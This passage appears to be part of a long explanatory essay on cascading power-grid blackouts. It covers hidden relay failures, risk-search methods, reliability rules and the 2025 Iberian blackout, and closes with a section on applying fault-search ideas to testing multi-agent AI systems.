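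That shortcut fails if the defects have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineer copied one bad setting to all eight relays. Then there is a 1% chance that a fault could take out all eight lines, compared with 10⁻¹⁶ if each relay independently had a 1% chance of being defective. Since settings are the leading cause of misoperations in the western data, a shared bad setting seems a more realistic worry than eight separate broken timers.

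### Simulating relays that might fail

Chen and colleagues put hidden failures into a cascade simulator and ran it on a 179-bus model of the western North American grid and on a standard 118-bus test network. Each run follows these steps:

1. Trip a line at random and recalculate the flows with the DC model.
2. If a line is now over its limit, trip it and recalculate.
3. If no line is over its limit, look at every line that shares a bus with the last one to trip. Each has a small chance of a false trip, normally 1%. At most one line trips at a time.
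4. After every three trips, or if the grid splits, adjust generation and shed as little load as possible to clear the overloads.
5. When nothing more trips, record the load lost.

In each cascade, a relay can trip falsely only the first time its line is exposed. If it doesn't, the model treats it as sound from then on, which makes the cascade spread outwards to newly exposed lines. The probability of a false trip is also meant to rise with load, from 1% at a line's limit to 100% at 1.4 times the limit. But step 2 has already tripped every line over its limit, so the increase never seems to apply.

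At a 1% chance each, a particular sequence of four false trips would come up about once in 100 million tries, so ordinary simulation would hardly ever produce one. Chen and colleagues use importance sampling instead, which means that they simulate with higher probabilities and then correct the result:

weight of a sequence = its actual probability / its probability in the simulation

If the simulation set the chance of each trip at 10% instead of 1%, the same four trips would occur together about once in 10,000 runs. The program would count each occurrence as about one ten-thousandth of a cascade, with a small adjustment for the relays that did not trip.

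Reducing the false-trip probability made large blackouts rarer in the model but did not eliminate them. With faster control, where the program adjusted generation after every trip instead of every fourth trip, the expected loss of load on the western grid fell by almost 60%.

The paper gives only weak support for the 1% figure. Chen and colleagues found that a value of about this size made their blackout sizes resemble NERC's records. As a rough check, they note that the western grid had about 150 major disturbances in 16 years, and that a typical one involved four or five unlikely relay failures. They assume that a cascade could start in any cycle of the alternating current, 60 times a second. That gives a probability of about five in a billion per cycle, and the fifth root of this is about 2%. But the result depends on that assumption, since the same calculation would give about 25% if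 a cascade could start only once an hour. The recent misoperation rates are better evidence for a figure near 1%, though the conversion is crude. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Risk Assessment of Power System Catastrophic Failures and Hidden Failure Monitoring*, addresses the problem more directly, with a step-by-step method for estimating a relay's hidden-failure probability.

The resemblance to NERC's blackout sizes also doesn't show that hidden failures produced those sizes. According to Chen and colleagues, two models with different mechanisms, OPA and CASCADE, gave similar patterns. They call their own model an oversimplification and say its results are right qualitatively but not necessarily quantitatively. The model can show that relays and response times matter, but it isn't suitable for predicting which line will trip next.

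### From a list of dangerous combinations to a risk

The Random Chemistry search produced a long list of trigger sets with no probabilities. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, added them. They define risk as the sum, over all combinations of initial outages, of

probability of the combination × size of the blackout it causes

Monte Carlo sampling, the usual way to estimate such a sum, draws outages at random according to their probabilities and averages the results. Most draws cause no blackout, so the average takes many draws to settle. Rezaei and colleagues instead add up the contributions of only the minimal trigger sets that Random Chemistry finds. A dangerous pair with outage probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a blackout of size S contributes p₁ × p₂ × S. This also covers every larger combination that contains the pair, if the additional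 outages don't change the blackout's size. The researchers checked that assumption on triples and concluded that it raised the total by only about 0.6%. Finally, they scale up the sum to allow for sets the search hasn't found.

They tested the method on a 73-bus test grid and on the Polish model from the earlier search, assuming that branches averaged about one outage a year, each lasting an hour. On the Polish grid they found all 540 dangerous pairs and 38,212 of an estimated 64,000 dangerous triples. After a million simulations, the 95% interval for the risk was 50.07 to 50.36 kW with Random Chemistry and 44.54 to 62.84 kW with Monte Carlo. These figures are small compared with the load of 24,600 MW because they are losses averaged over time. Random Chemistry was more than a hundred times faster than Monte Carlo on both grids.

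The result can also guide spending. Halving the outage probability of three branches, for example by trimming trees more aggressively, cut the estimated risk on the Polish grid by 33%. This finding is much easier to act on than a list of tens of thousands of combinations.

On the 73-bus grid, the risk of the largest blackouts peaked at about 70% of normal load when an optimiser chose the cheapest secure pattern of generation. At higher loads, more of the power came from plants near the customers, which reduced the load on the long lines. A planner who tests only the annual peak in demand may therefore miss the riskiest hours, as the light-load Saturday night in Germany also suggests.

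Triples that didn't already contain a dangerous pair contributed less than 1% of the risk in the Polish case. There are about 120 times as many dangerous triples as pairs, but each needs one more outage, with a probability of about one in 10,000. The conclusion that checking pairs is enough assumes that outages are independent, and that assumption matters most here. If the additional outage had a 1% chance instead, because the earlier ones had exposed a relay, triples might contribute about as much as pairs. That is an upper limit, because a fault exposes only nearby relays and many of the dangerous triples are spread out.

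### Outages that tend to come together

Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, dropped the assumption of independence. Their method uses a copula, a mathematical function that links the probabilities of separate events. Each branch has a margin of safety that varies at random, and the branch fails when the margin falls below zero. Its own outage probability stays the same as before, but the margins of nearby branches tend to fall together. The correlation between branches i and j is

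ρᵢⱼ = ρ₀ e^(−dᵢⱼ/L)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, ρ₀ is the correlation at zero distance and L sets how quickly it fades. Clarfeld and colleagues tried values of ρ₀ up to 0.15 and of L up to 300 km, on the Polish grid and on a synthetic model of the western United States with 10,000 buses. For the western grid, they could give only a range for the number of dangerous triples, and so for the risk.

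| Grid | Correlation between outages | Risk (MW) | Share of risk from triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | none | 0.039 | under 1% |
| Polish | strongest tested | 0.229 | about 9% |
| Western US | none | 0.065 to 0.067 | 3 to 5% |
| Western US | strongest tested | 0.280 to 0.304 | 16 to 24% |

Even the weakest correlation that Clarfeld and colleagues tested raised the risk on the Polish grid from 0.039 to 0.059 MW. They report increases of 149% to 582% on this grid, but those figures are the correlated risk as a percentage of the uncorrelated risk. The actual increases are 49% to 482%, which is still a lot for an assumption that many earlier studies left out.

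Even the strongest correlation has a much weaker effect than a hidden failure. With an outage probability of about one in 10,000, a correlation of 0.15 makes it nearly eight times as likely that two adjacent branches are out together. But if one of them is out, the chance that the other is out too is still only about 0.08%, compared with 1% for the relay defect in the earlier example. The copula does link branches hundreds of kilometres apart, as a large storm might, while a relay defect affects only its surroundings. Clarfeld and colleagues name relay failures, storms, earthquakes and attacks as common causes, but one smooth curve can't describe all of them well.

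Correlation also changes which branches matter most. In *Assessing Risk from Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Failures*, an earlier version of the study, limited to pairs of failures, Clarfeld, Eppstein and colleagues ranked the Polish branches by their effect on the risk. Adding correlation hardly changed the ranking as a whole, but it noticeably changed the order of the top ten. That order would matter to a utility with money for three upgrades, but the Polish results can't be used to choose them, because the real positions of the lines are not public and both studies had to invent a map.

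### What the simulators leave out

Every estimate of this kind depends on the simulator used to determine whether a combination of failures causes a blackout. The main types of simulator differ a lot in what they represent.

| Type | What it calculates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | which parts stay connected, often with simple rules for moving load to neighbours | how power divides among lines, voltage, frequency |
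| DC | power flows and overloads | voltage, reactive power, frequency |
| AC | also voltage and reactive power, and so what a distance relay would measure | how generators speed up, slow down or fall out of step |
| Dynamic | generator speeds, voltage controls and relay timers from moment to moment | anything missing from the data on thousands of devices |

A topological model might show that a line connects two regions, but not that the line is about to overload. Simulating the failures described earlier requires only a DC model with the right settings for the first trips in Germany, but at least an AC model for the loss of Sammis-Star and a dynamic model for the split of Europe.

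More detailed simulators have their own problems. An AC calculation sometimes finds no solution, either because the voltage would collapse or because the numerical method failed. *Anatomy of power system blackouts* used this failure to converge as one of its signs of danger, which is sensible for finding places to investigate but will produce some false alarms. A dynamic simulator needs the settings of relays, generators and controls, which often belong to different companies. If a setting is wrong, the simulated cascade will be wrong too, however detailed the model. No type of simulator includes a hidden defect unless somebody adds it.

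Rezaei and colleagues used a DC simulator and acknowledge that it omits voltage collapse, dynamic instability and hidden failures in protection. They expect their method to work with any simulator that reports the size of a blackout. The algorithm can run with any such simulator, but a different one could produce a different list of dangerous pairs and a different set of three branches to upgrade.

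Two studies of the Polish grid found different numbers of dangerous combinations, even though both used versions of the same DC simulator on a model of the same winter peak. Eppstein and Hines found 336 dangerous pairs, and Rezaei and colleagues found 540. They estimated 26,900 and 64,000 dangerous triples, respectively. The studies adjusted line limits and generation differently to make the grid N-1 secure, and they defined a large cascade differently. For Eppstein and Hines, it had to cut off 10% of the buses from the biggest island, and for Rezaei and colleagues, it had to shed 5% of the load. The counts therefore depend on these choices as well as on the grid.

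Two simulators might also agree because they leave out the same things. Comparing a model with records of a real disturbance is a better test, but it takes far more work, as the investigators of the 2003 blackout found.

### Can the missing events go on the list?

Researchers who favour searching can fairly reply that search algorithms don't require the events to be line outages. Random Chemistry, for example, needs only a list of events and a simulator that reports whether a combination of them causes a large blackout. The list could include "the zone 3 timer at this substation is stuck", "this relay trips at 2,100 A", "the control room has no alarms" or "the operators take 40 minutes to respond". Rezaei and colleagues call it trivial to add other kinds of contingencies, such as generator outages. The search could then find that a fallen line, a bad setting and a failed alarm together cause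 a large blackout, a combination that engineers might not have thought to test. These researchers would therefore treat a known omission as a reason to enlarge the event set and improve the simulator, not to give up searching.

How much this helps depends on what a planner could have listed before the blackout. The evidence from the two cases examined in detail is mixed.

| What contributed | Could a planner have listed it? | A cheap way to check |
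|---|---|---|
| Relay on Sammis-Star that responded to heavy load at low voltage | yes, from the owner's settings | one calculation per relay |
| 2,100 A relay setting at Wehrendorf | yes, RWE had the figure | compare the two companies' files |
| Trees under three Ohio lines | yes, as the joint loss of lines with the same maintenance | one simulation per group of lines |
| Alarm process that stalled and then disabled the backup server | only by its effect, "no alarms for an hour" | a drill without alarms |
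| Ohio line that stopped MISO's state estimator from working | not from its effect on power flows | run the estimator with each line's status wrong |
| Small European plants that disconnected at 49.5 Hz | yes, from the connection rules | add up the capacity at each setting |

A planner could have listed most of these events, at least by their effects. For example, a planner could have asked what would happen if FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms, without foreseeing the software fault.

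However, the table is short because it was written with hindsight. A planner in 2002 would have had thousands of equally plausible entries, with nothing to distinguish these six from the rest. The last column also weakens the case for searching through combinations, because most of its checks look at one relay, file or line at a time and don't require such a search.

The computing time a longer list adds depends on how the planner extends it. The Polish grid has 2,896 branches. Adding one possible relay defect at each end of every branch brings the list to 8,688 events. The number of pairs rises from 4.2 million to 37.7 million, and the number of triples from 4 billion to 109 billion. At 0.4 seconds per simulation, about the average that Rezaei and colleagues report, one computer would need 175 days for the pairs instead of 19, and nearly 1,400 years for the triples.

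Most of those cases are pointless to simulate, since a relay defect does nothing until a fault occurs in its region of vulnerability. Starting from each line outage and trying only the relays it exposes takes far less computation. With eight relays per outage, trying all 256 patterns for all 2,896 branches would take 741,376 simulations, or about three and a half days, which is less work than checking every pair of lines. This covers only the first round of false trips, each of which can expose more relays. Starting from pairs of outages, with 16 exposed relays and every pattern of response, would take about 275 billion simulations. Allowing no more than two false trips would reduce that to 574 million.

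Those who favor searching are therefore right about relays. A search that includes relays locally is practical, and its results are unusually easy to use. If it finds that a particular line and relay together cause a blackout, the owner knows which relay to test. Checking every relay directly for unsuitable settings takes even less work and doesn't depend on the search finding the right combination.

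Alarms and operators are harder to add. Delays can vary in length, so a planner who allows four possible response times for each of three actions has 64 versions of every case. The simulator that Rezaei and colleagues used also has no operators who respond to alarms, so adding an alarm failure to its event set would change nothing. Chen and colleagues' periodic adjustment of generation is a rough substitute for control, and the 60% drop in losses shows how much the speed of control can matter. To find out which software failures are dangerous, a planner would first have to model what the operators would have done with working alarms, and how quickly, which is much harder to establish than the setting of a relay.

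## Rules and defences that do not depend on knowing the trigger

Many of the rules that followed the 2003 and 2006 blackouts, and two blackouts in India in 2012, remove a common weakness or limit the damage without requiring anyone to predict the next combination of failures. A relay that tolerates heavy load at low voltage, for example, is an improvement whichever line fails first.

### What planners must study and what they must fix

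The first recommendation of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was to make the reliability rules mandatory. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and since June 2007 US companies have faced fines for breaking NERC's standards.

NERC's planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, took effect in July 2023. It divides contingencies into planning events and extreme events, and requires a corrective plan only when a grid fails the test for a planning event.

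| Event | If the grid fails the test |
|---|---|
| one element lost | planner must correct it, normally without relying on load shedding |
| a generator lost, time to readjust, then a second element lost | the same |
| a line or transformer lost, time to readjust, then another | planner must correct it, but the plan may include load shedding |
| two circuits on the same towers lost together | the same |
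| two unrelated elements lost before anyone can readjust | planner must consider remedies if there is a cascade, but need not adopt any |
| a whole substation, or every line in a shared corridor, lost | the same |

Planners don't have to simulate every case. They choose the ones they expect to be most severe and keep a record of their reasons.

If lines A and B in the three-line city share towers, the planner must have a remedy for losing both, such as a plan to disconnect 400 MW of customers. If they follow separate routes, their simultaneous loss is an extreme event, and the planner may consider the danger and leave it unaddressed. The three Ohio lines that hit trees followed different routes, so a planner who found that combination today would not have to fix it either. Limiting spending this way is defensible because the list of conceivable extreme events is endless, but it means that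 planners can find a dangerous combination that nobody is required to remove.

Other NERC standards deal with particular weaknesses from 2003. Under the main criterion of the relay loadability standard, a relay must not trip at 150% of the line's four-hour rating with the voltage at 85% of normal. For Sammis-Star, those conditions correspond to an impedance of about 52 ohms using FirstEnergy's rating, or about 63 ohms using the lower rating that the neighbouring companies used. The line tripped at about 69 ohms, so a relay that met the standard under either rating would have kept it in service.

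The vegetation standard requires owners to keep trees a minimum distance from major lines and to inspect the lines at least once a year. The distance requirement matters more than the inspections, because FirstEnergy was already inspecting its lines from the air twice a year.

Operators must now assess the grid, including the effects of the next loss, at least every 30 minutes. That may still be too slow, since the first two line failures in Ohio were 26 minutes apart. A more precise rule requires a separate monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails.

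### Europe and India

The European Union's 2017 guideline on system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, gave the continent the legally binding rules that ERGEG had asked for. Each operator must run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. The analysis must cover an "observability area", which includes the relevant parts of neighbouring grids, and the operator's contingency list must include outages there. Neighbouring operators must also exchange the protection settings of lines whose outages are on each other's contingency lists.

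These rules address both gaps from 2006, which were the untested outages in E.ON's grid and the overlooked relay setting at Wehrendorf. But a duty to exchange data doesn't ensure that anyone enters it in the model. Operators also choose the outside elements largely by their effect on power flows, so they could still leave out an outage like Stuart-Atlanta.

On 30 July 2012, India's Northern Region grid collapsed, affecting about 36,000 MW of load. The next day, the Northern, Eastern and North-Eastern regions collapsed, affecting about 48,000 MW. India's Enquiry Committee (2012) found that both collapses followed the loss of a heavily loaded link between regions. The link's relay had mistaken heavy load for a fault, and the state control centres had done too little to reduce the load when told to. The Indian Electricity Grid Code of 2023 requires companies to audit their protection systems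 every year and to have outsiders audit substations of 220 kilovolts and above every five years. It also sets a normal frequency band of 49.90 to 50.05 Hz and four stages of automatic load shedding below that band.

### Load shedding in steps

Underfrequency load shedding relays measure only frequency, so they react in the same way to a lost power plant, a lost import or a grid that has split.

Suppose an island needs 10,000 MW and has only 8,800 MW of generation. Its rotating machines store 40,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. If nothing else responds, the frequency falls at

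50 × shortfall / (2 × stored energy) = 50 × 1,200 / 80,000 = 0.75 Hz per second

Relays disconnect 500 MW of customers at 49.0 Hz and another 500 MW at each further drop of 0.2 Hz.

| Time | Frequency | Total load shed | Balance afterwards | Frequency then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.0 Hz | 0 MW | 1,200 MW short | falls 0.75 Hz per second |
| 1.3 s | 49.0 Hz | 500 MW | 700 MW short | falls 0.44 Hz per second |
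| 1.8 s | 48.8 Hz | 1,000 MW | 200 MW short | falls 0.13 Hz per second |
| 3.4 s | 48.6 Hz | 1,500 MW | 300 MW too much | rises 0.19 Hz per second |

The scheme sheds a little more than the shortfall, and the remaining generators then reduce their output to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz. (Real relays take a fraction of a second to act, and generators and loads also respond to frequency, which this sum leaves out.)

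Suppose that 500 MW of small generators disconnect at 49.5 Hz, as many did in western Europe in 2006. The shortfall grows to 1,700 MW before any customer is disconnected, and the island needs a fourth step of load shedding at 48.4 Hz. The western European grid survived its generator losses, but in 2012 India's relays disconnected too little load to save the northern grid. European rules now require new generators of 0.8 kilowatts or more to stay connected for at least some time between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. A separate European code requires load shedding to start at 49 Hz, proceed in at least six steps and cover about half of all load by 48 Hz.

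### Voltage, islands and margin

Undervoltage load shedding disconnects customers in an area where voltage stays too low for several seconds. It suits the slow voltage decline that threatened Cleveland, and the Task Force recommended that utilities consider it. The voltage that should trigger it is hard to choose. Voltage at the Star substation was about 91% of normal just before the Sammis-Star line tripped, so a relay there set at 90% would not have disconnected customers in time.

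Controlled islanding deliberately splits a grid into parts that each have roughly enough generation for their own load. Europe's uncontrolled split in 2006 left parts without this balance. But the best place to cut depends on the power flows at that moment, and cutting too early causes a disturbance that might not otherwise have happened.

Operators can also stay further from the limits at all times by importing less power, running more plants near customers or accepting a narrower range of voltages. This margin helps against failures that nobody has listed, but customers pay for it every day, including the great majority of days when nothing goes wrong.

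Talukdar, Apt and colleagues argued in *Cascading Failures: Survival versus Prevention* (2003) that because large blackouts can't be eliminated, society should make sure essential services keep working through them.

### Repair the weak points or keep more margin?

Researchers disagree about whether to concentrate on searching for triggers or on increasing the margin everywhere. The practical argument for searching is that a few branches recur in many of the most likely trigger sets. Making three branches more reliable cut the estimated risk on the Polish grid by a third, and few measures that increase the margin everywhere would cost as little.

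The physicists Benjamin Carreras and David Newman and the electrical engineer Ian Dobson doubt that such gains last. With Poole, in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), they examined 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Blackout frequency fell roughly as a power of size, so large blackouts were much more common than they would be if sizes had a thin-tailed distribution.

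In one simple power law, blackouts above 10,000 MW are a tenth as common as those above 1,000 MW. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 MW, blackouts above 10,000 MW would be about 66 million times rarer than those above 1,000 MW. If sizes follow a power law, planners can't treat very large blackouts as freak events and concentrate on the ordinary ones.

Carreras and colleagues explain the pattern with their OPA model, in which demand grows slowly and companies upgrade the lines involved in blackouts. Growing demand uses up spare capacity while blackouts are rare, and upgrades restore it once blackouts become common. The grid therefore settles near the loading at which large cascades become likely, whatever its initial loading.

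If that is right, preventing small failures can backfire. In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras, Lynch and colleagues changed the model so that operators could handle overloads on a few lines, and lines failed only when many were overloaded at once. This made small blackouts rarer but large ones more frequent. Small blackouts help prompt upgrades in this model, so a grid with fewer of them can drift closer to its limits.

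The size distribution is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the danger itself. Fifteen years of records contain only a few of the largest blackouts, and storms, which cause many blackouts, also vary greatly in size. CASCADE and the hidden-failure model also count against the explanation, because they produce similar results without a slow cycle of growth and upgrades. This objection comes partly from Dobson's own work, since he helped develop both models.

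The long-term record is at least consistent with the pessimistic view. In *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), Hines, Apt and Talukdar found that large blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. Hines later helped to develop Random Chemistry, so a researcher can evidently accept this finding and still look for weak branches.

Much of the disagreement is about what companies do after a repair. The one-third reduction on the Polish grid depends on loads and flows staying the same. If a line is enlarged, companies may sell more power over it until it is as heavily loaded as the old one, which would remove much of the gain. Trimming a tree or correcting a relay setting creates no new capacity to sell, so the benefit seems more likely to last. Regulators can also break the cycle in the OPA model by requiring a fixed margin, but only if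 they keep enforcing it during long periods without blackouts.

### A blackout that spread through high voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of grid operators that succeeded UCTE, published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The blackout was the first in Europe to spread through voltages that were too high.

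A high-voltage line both produces and consumes reactive power. Production stays fairly constant, while consumption rises with the square of the current. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it consumes, which raises the voltage. Equipment such as a generator or a shunt reactor (a large coil) has to absorb the surplus.

The day was mild and sunny, and wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's power, much of it from the south-west. Few conventional plants that could adjust voltage were running there. Spanish rules required most renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage.

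From 12:03, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated for almost five minutes. The operator, Red Eléctrica, traced this to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. At 12:19 a second oscillation began, between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators switched lines back in and cut exports to damp the oscillations. Both measures worked, but they left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down.

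Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds, and then plants began to disconnect. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a power factor of 0.98, the reduction would have removed about 100 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power absorption.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada trips, with 355 MW of generation |
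| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips in five provinces within about a second |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | the Spanish grid collapses |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and losing them raised the local voltage from about 418 to 424 kilovolts. Each later trip also removed reactive power absorption and reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

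The Granada transformer tripped while the transmission voltage was well within Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts for this part of the grid. The relay was measuring the voltage on the plants' side of the transformer. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, infers in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the transformer had not adjusted quickly enough to the rising voltage. The Badajoz trips are less clear. Modern Power Systems reported from the panel's findings that one recording shows 435.4 kilovolts, but that the trip itself may already have affected this value.

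### The checks that Spain had passed

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid operators' coordinated calculations showed the system as N-1 secure throughout that morning. Red Eléctrica had also considered voltage control specifically. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another replaced it overnight. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) recounts that Red Eléctrica concluded from security assessments on the morning of 28 April that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

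Red Eléctrica (2025) says its daily calculations always assume that every generator meets its obligations, but several did not. Bialek notes that some conventional plants absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power requested, and that Spain had no penalty for this. The calculations may have been correct for the modelled grid, which had more voltage control than the real one. The shortfall resembles a hidden failure, except that Red Eléctrica could have found it by comparing its past requests with what the plants actually absorbed.

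Red Eléctrica's claim that there was no sign at 12:00 of what was to come is hard to accept without qualification, given its own account. Two railway transformers near Zaragoza had tripped shortly after 11:00 as the voltage rose, which the company calls a prelude to the later events, and faint traces of the first oscillation went back to 10:30.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical. It describes repeated overvoltages and disconnections in earlier periods, and more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. The number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for the day was the lowest recorded in 2025. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review. Spain's regulator has since opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies, so each side has a reason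 to emphasise the other's role.

The scale that European operators use to classify incidents would not have covered most of the warning signs. According to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the oscillations met none of the scale's criteria. Spanish voltages stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but a voltage violation has to last longer than 30 seconds to count.

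Red Eléctrica describes the blackout as beyond the N-1 criterion and numbers the failures up to N-12. That count makes the event look less foreseeable than it was, because most of the later failures were trips that the earlier ones helped to cause. The initial failures were far fewer, perhaps only the fall in renewable output and the Granada trip, on a grid already short of voltage control. No published analysis has established a minimal trigger set.

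### Why load shedding did not stop it

As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and the automatic devices worked as designed. They disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at pumped-storage plants at 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and other customers from 49 Hz.

But high voltage had caused the shortage of power. Disconnecting customers lightened the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. In the earlier example, suppose that each 500 MW of load shedding raises the voltage enough to disconnect another 500 MW of generation. The island is still 1,200 MW short after every step, and the frequency keeps falling until there is no more load to shed.

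According to Bialek, though, the investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. More inertia, the stored energy that slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe either, according to the panel's conclusions quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

Separating Iberia from the rest of Europe worked better. When Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of the continent, relays opened the lines to France and kept the disturbance from spreading. Red Eléctrica argues that a similar separation inside Spain could not confine this kind of event to one region, because its network is too interconnected and overvoltage relays are too difficult to coordinate.

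The defence plan had no fast response to high voltage. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to connect the rest by hand, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. The panel recommended that defence plans take account of fast voltage changes. Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025.

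### What Iberia adds to the dispute

Most of the searches described earlier use the DC model, which leaves out voltage, so they would have missed this blackout however many combinations they tried. An ordinary N-1 check includes voltage but usually evaluates the transmission grid after it has settled, while the Granada relay responded to the voltage inside a plant's own network.

Albustami and Taha built a screening method for this gap. For each possible event, such as a plant trip, a drop in output or a reactor being switched, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the seconds before slower controls can respond. It treats a plant with missing relay data as unproven rather than safe. They tested it on four standard networks and on a 2,000-bus model that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, and it flagged every event that caused further trips within that time. This is good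 evidence that a search with the right simulator could have found the danger, but they did not test it on the actual Spanish grid. The data for that test would have been hard to get, since even the expert panel had difficulty getting information from some Spanish companies after the blackout.

Several of the repairs were also cheap, as those who favour searching would expect. At least ten of the plant disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation. An audit of relay settings could have found many of the faults behind them without searching through combinations of failures.

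Some evidence also supports a larger margin. Spain's 435-kilovolt limit was only 5 kilovolts below the level that generators had to withstand for an hour, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. No Portuguese generator disconnected before 12:33:18, but this can't be attributed entirely to the lower limit, because Portugal's renewable plants also helped to control voltage.

The OPA model measures stress mainly by how heavily lines are loaded. By that measure, Spain's grid was moving away from danger in the last half hour before the blackout, as operators cut exports and added lines. But the same actions used up the grid's margin for high voltage. Keeping a grid further from its limits is therefore complicated, because actions that move it away from one limit can bring it closer to another.

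Carreras and colleagues describe how suppressing small blackouts can lead to large ones over years, because fewer small blackouts lead to less investment. Damping the oscillations in Spain had a different kind of side effect, which took minutes and came from the physics of lightly loaded lines. A single blackout also can't confirm or refute a claim about how often blackouts of different sizes occur. EPRI's description of earlier overvoltages and disconnections bears more directly on the OPA model, in which small failures prompt upgrades. In Spain, voltage control improved only after the large blackout, despite these earlier failures.

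## What carries over to testing populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages to other agents. Companies increasingly combine agents, so that one divides up a job, others do the parts and another checks the result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, groups the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A power engineer would recognise two of its seven risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics.

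Testers could adapt the search for trigger sets by simulating a whole population of agents before deployment and looking for the smallest set of initial faults that starts a widespread failure. The faults could be mistaken or compromised agents, false or missing messages, or broken tools. The testers would first have to define a widespread failure, for example as more than a tenth of the agents acting on the same false claim.

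### Repair sets and trigger sets

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) comes close to such a search. Its method starts with a recorded run in which a group of agents failed. It changes one or more events in the record, replays the run and checks whether the failure goes away. It then lists every minimal set of events, up to a chosen size, whose repair would have prevented the failure.

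A trigger set is a group of failures that together cause the blackout, and a repair set is a group of failures whose reversal would prevent it. In the three-line city, losing lines A and B together causes the blackout, so restoring either one would prevent it. If losing either line alone were enough and both had failed, only restoring both would help. A method that names the single most suspicious event can't distinguish the case that needs one repair from the case that needs two.

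The replay method is the same kind of test that investigators of the 2003 blackout ran when they put the Eastlake 5 generator back into their model and the emergency overloads disappeared. Both tests start from a failure that has already happened, so a tester who wants a warning before deployment has to invent the faults.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) generates test inputs for individual applications rather than populations of agents. It treats each input as a combination of features, such as its content, its persuasiveness and its share of misspelled words. Eight features with five values each give 390,625 combinations. A guided search, which uses earlier results to choose the next inputs, found more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. However, a search that aimed only for failures kept finding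 the same few types. Rewarding variety as well produced fewer failures but more types of failure in all five systems tested. That seems more useful to a tester, because repairing one defect can remove many similar failures.

### One fault at a time

Experiments on groups of agents have mostly introduced one fault per run, so they resemble N-1 tests. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, with agents in flat, sequential and hierarchical arrangements. Their software intercepted messages between agents and could drop, delay or repeat them, or damage their content. The researchers checked that each fault had reached the receiver, and they passed fault-free messages through the same software for comparison.

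Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. This share was 76.2% for faults that removed part of a message, because the shortened message still looked valid.

The flat arrangement completed 53.0% of its tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Zhou and colleagues injected faults at three stages, and almost all of the flat arrangement's advantage came from the last stage, when one agent hands its evidence to another that checks it or makes the decision. In the flat arrangement, the receiving agent could often get the evidence by another path. At the other two stages, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point, so the result does not mean that flat groups resist faults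 in general.

The arrangement also mattered more than the choice of language model. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which injects wrong content, delays and badly formatted replies into agents' tools, similarly concludes that larger models do not tolerate such faults better.

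### How far a false statement spreads

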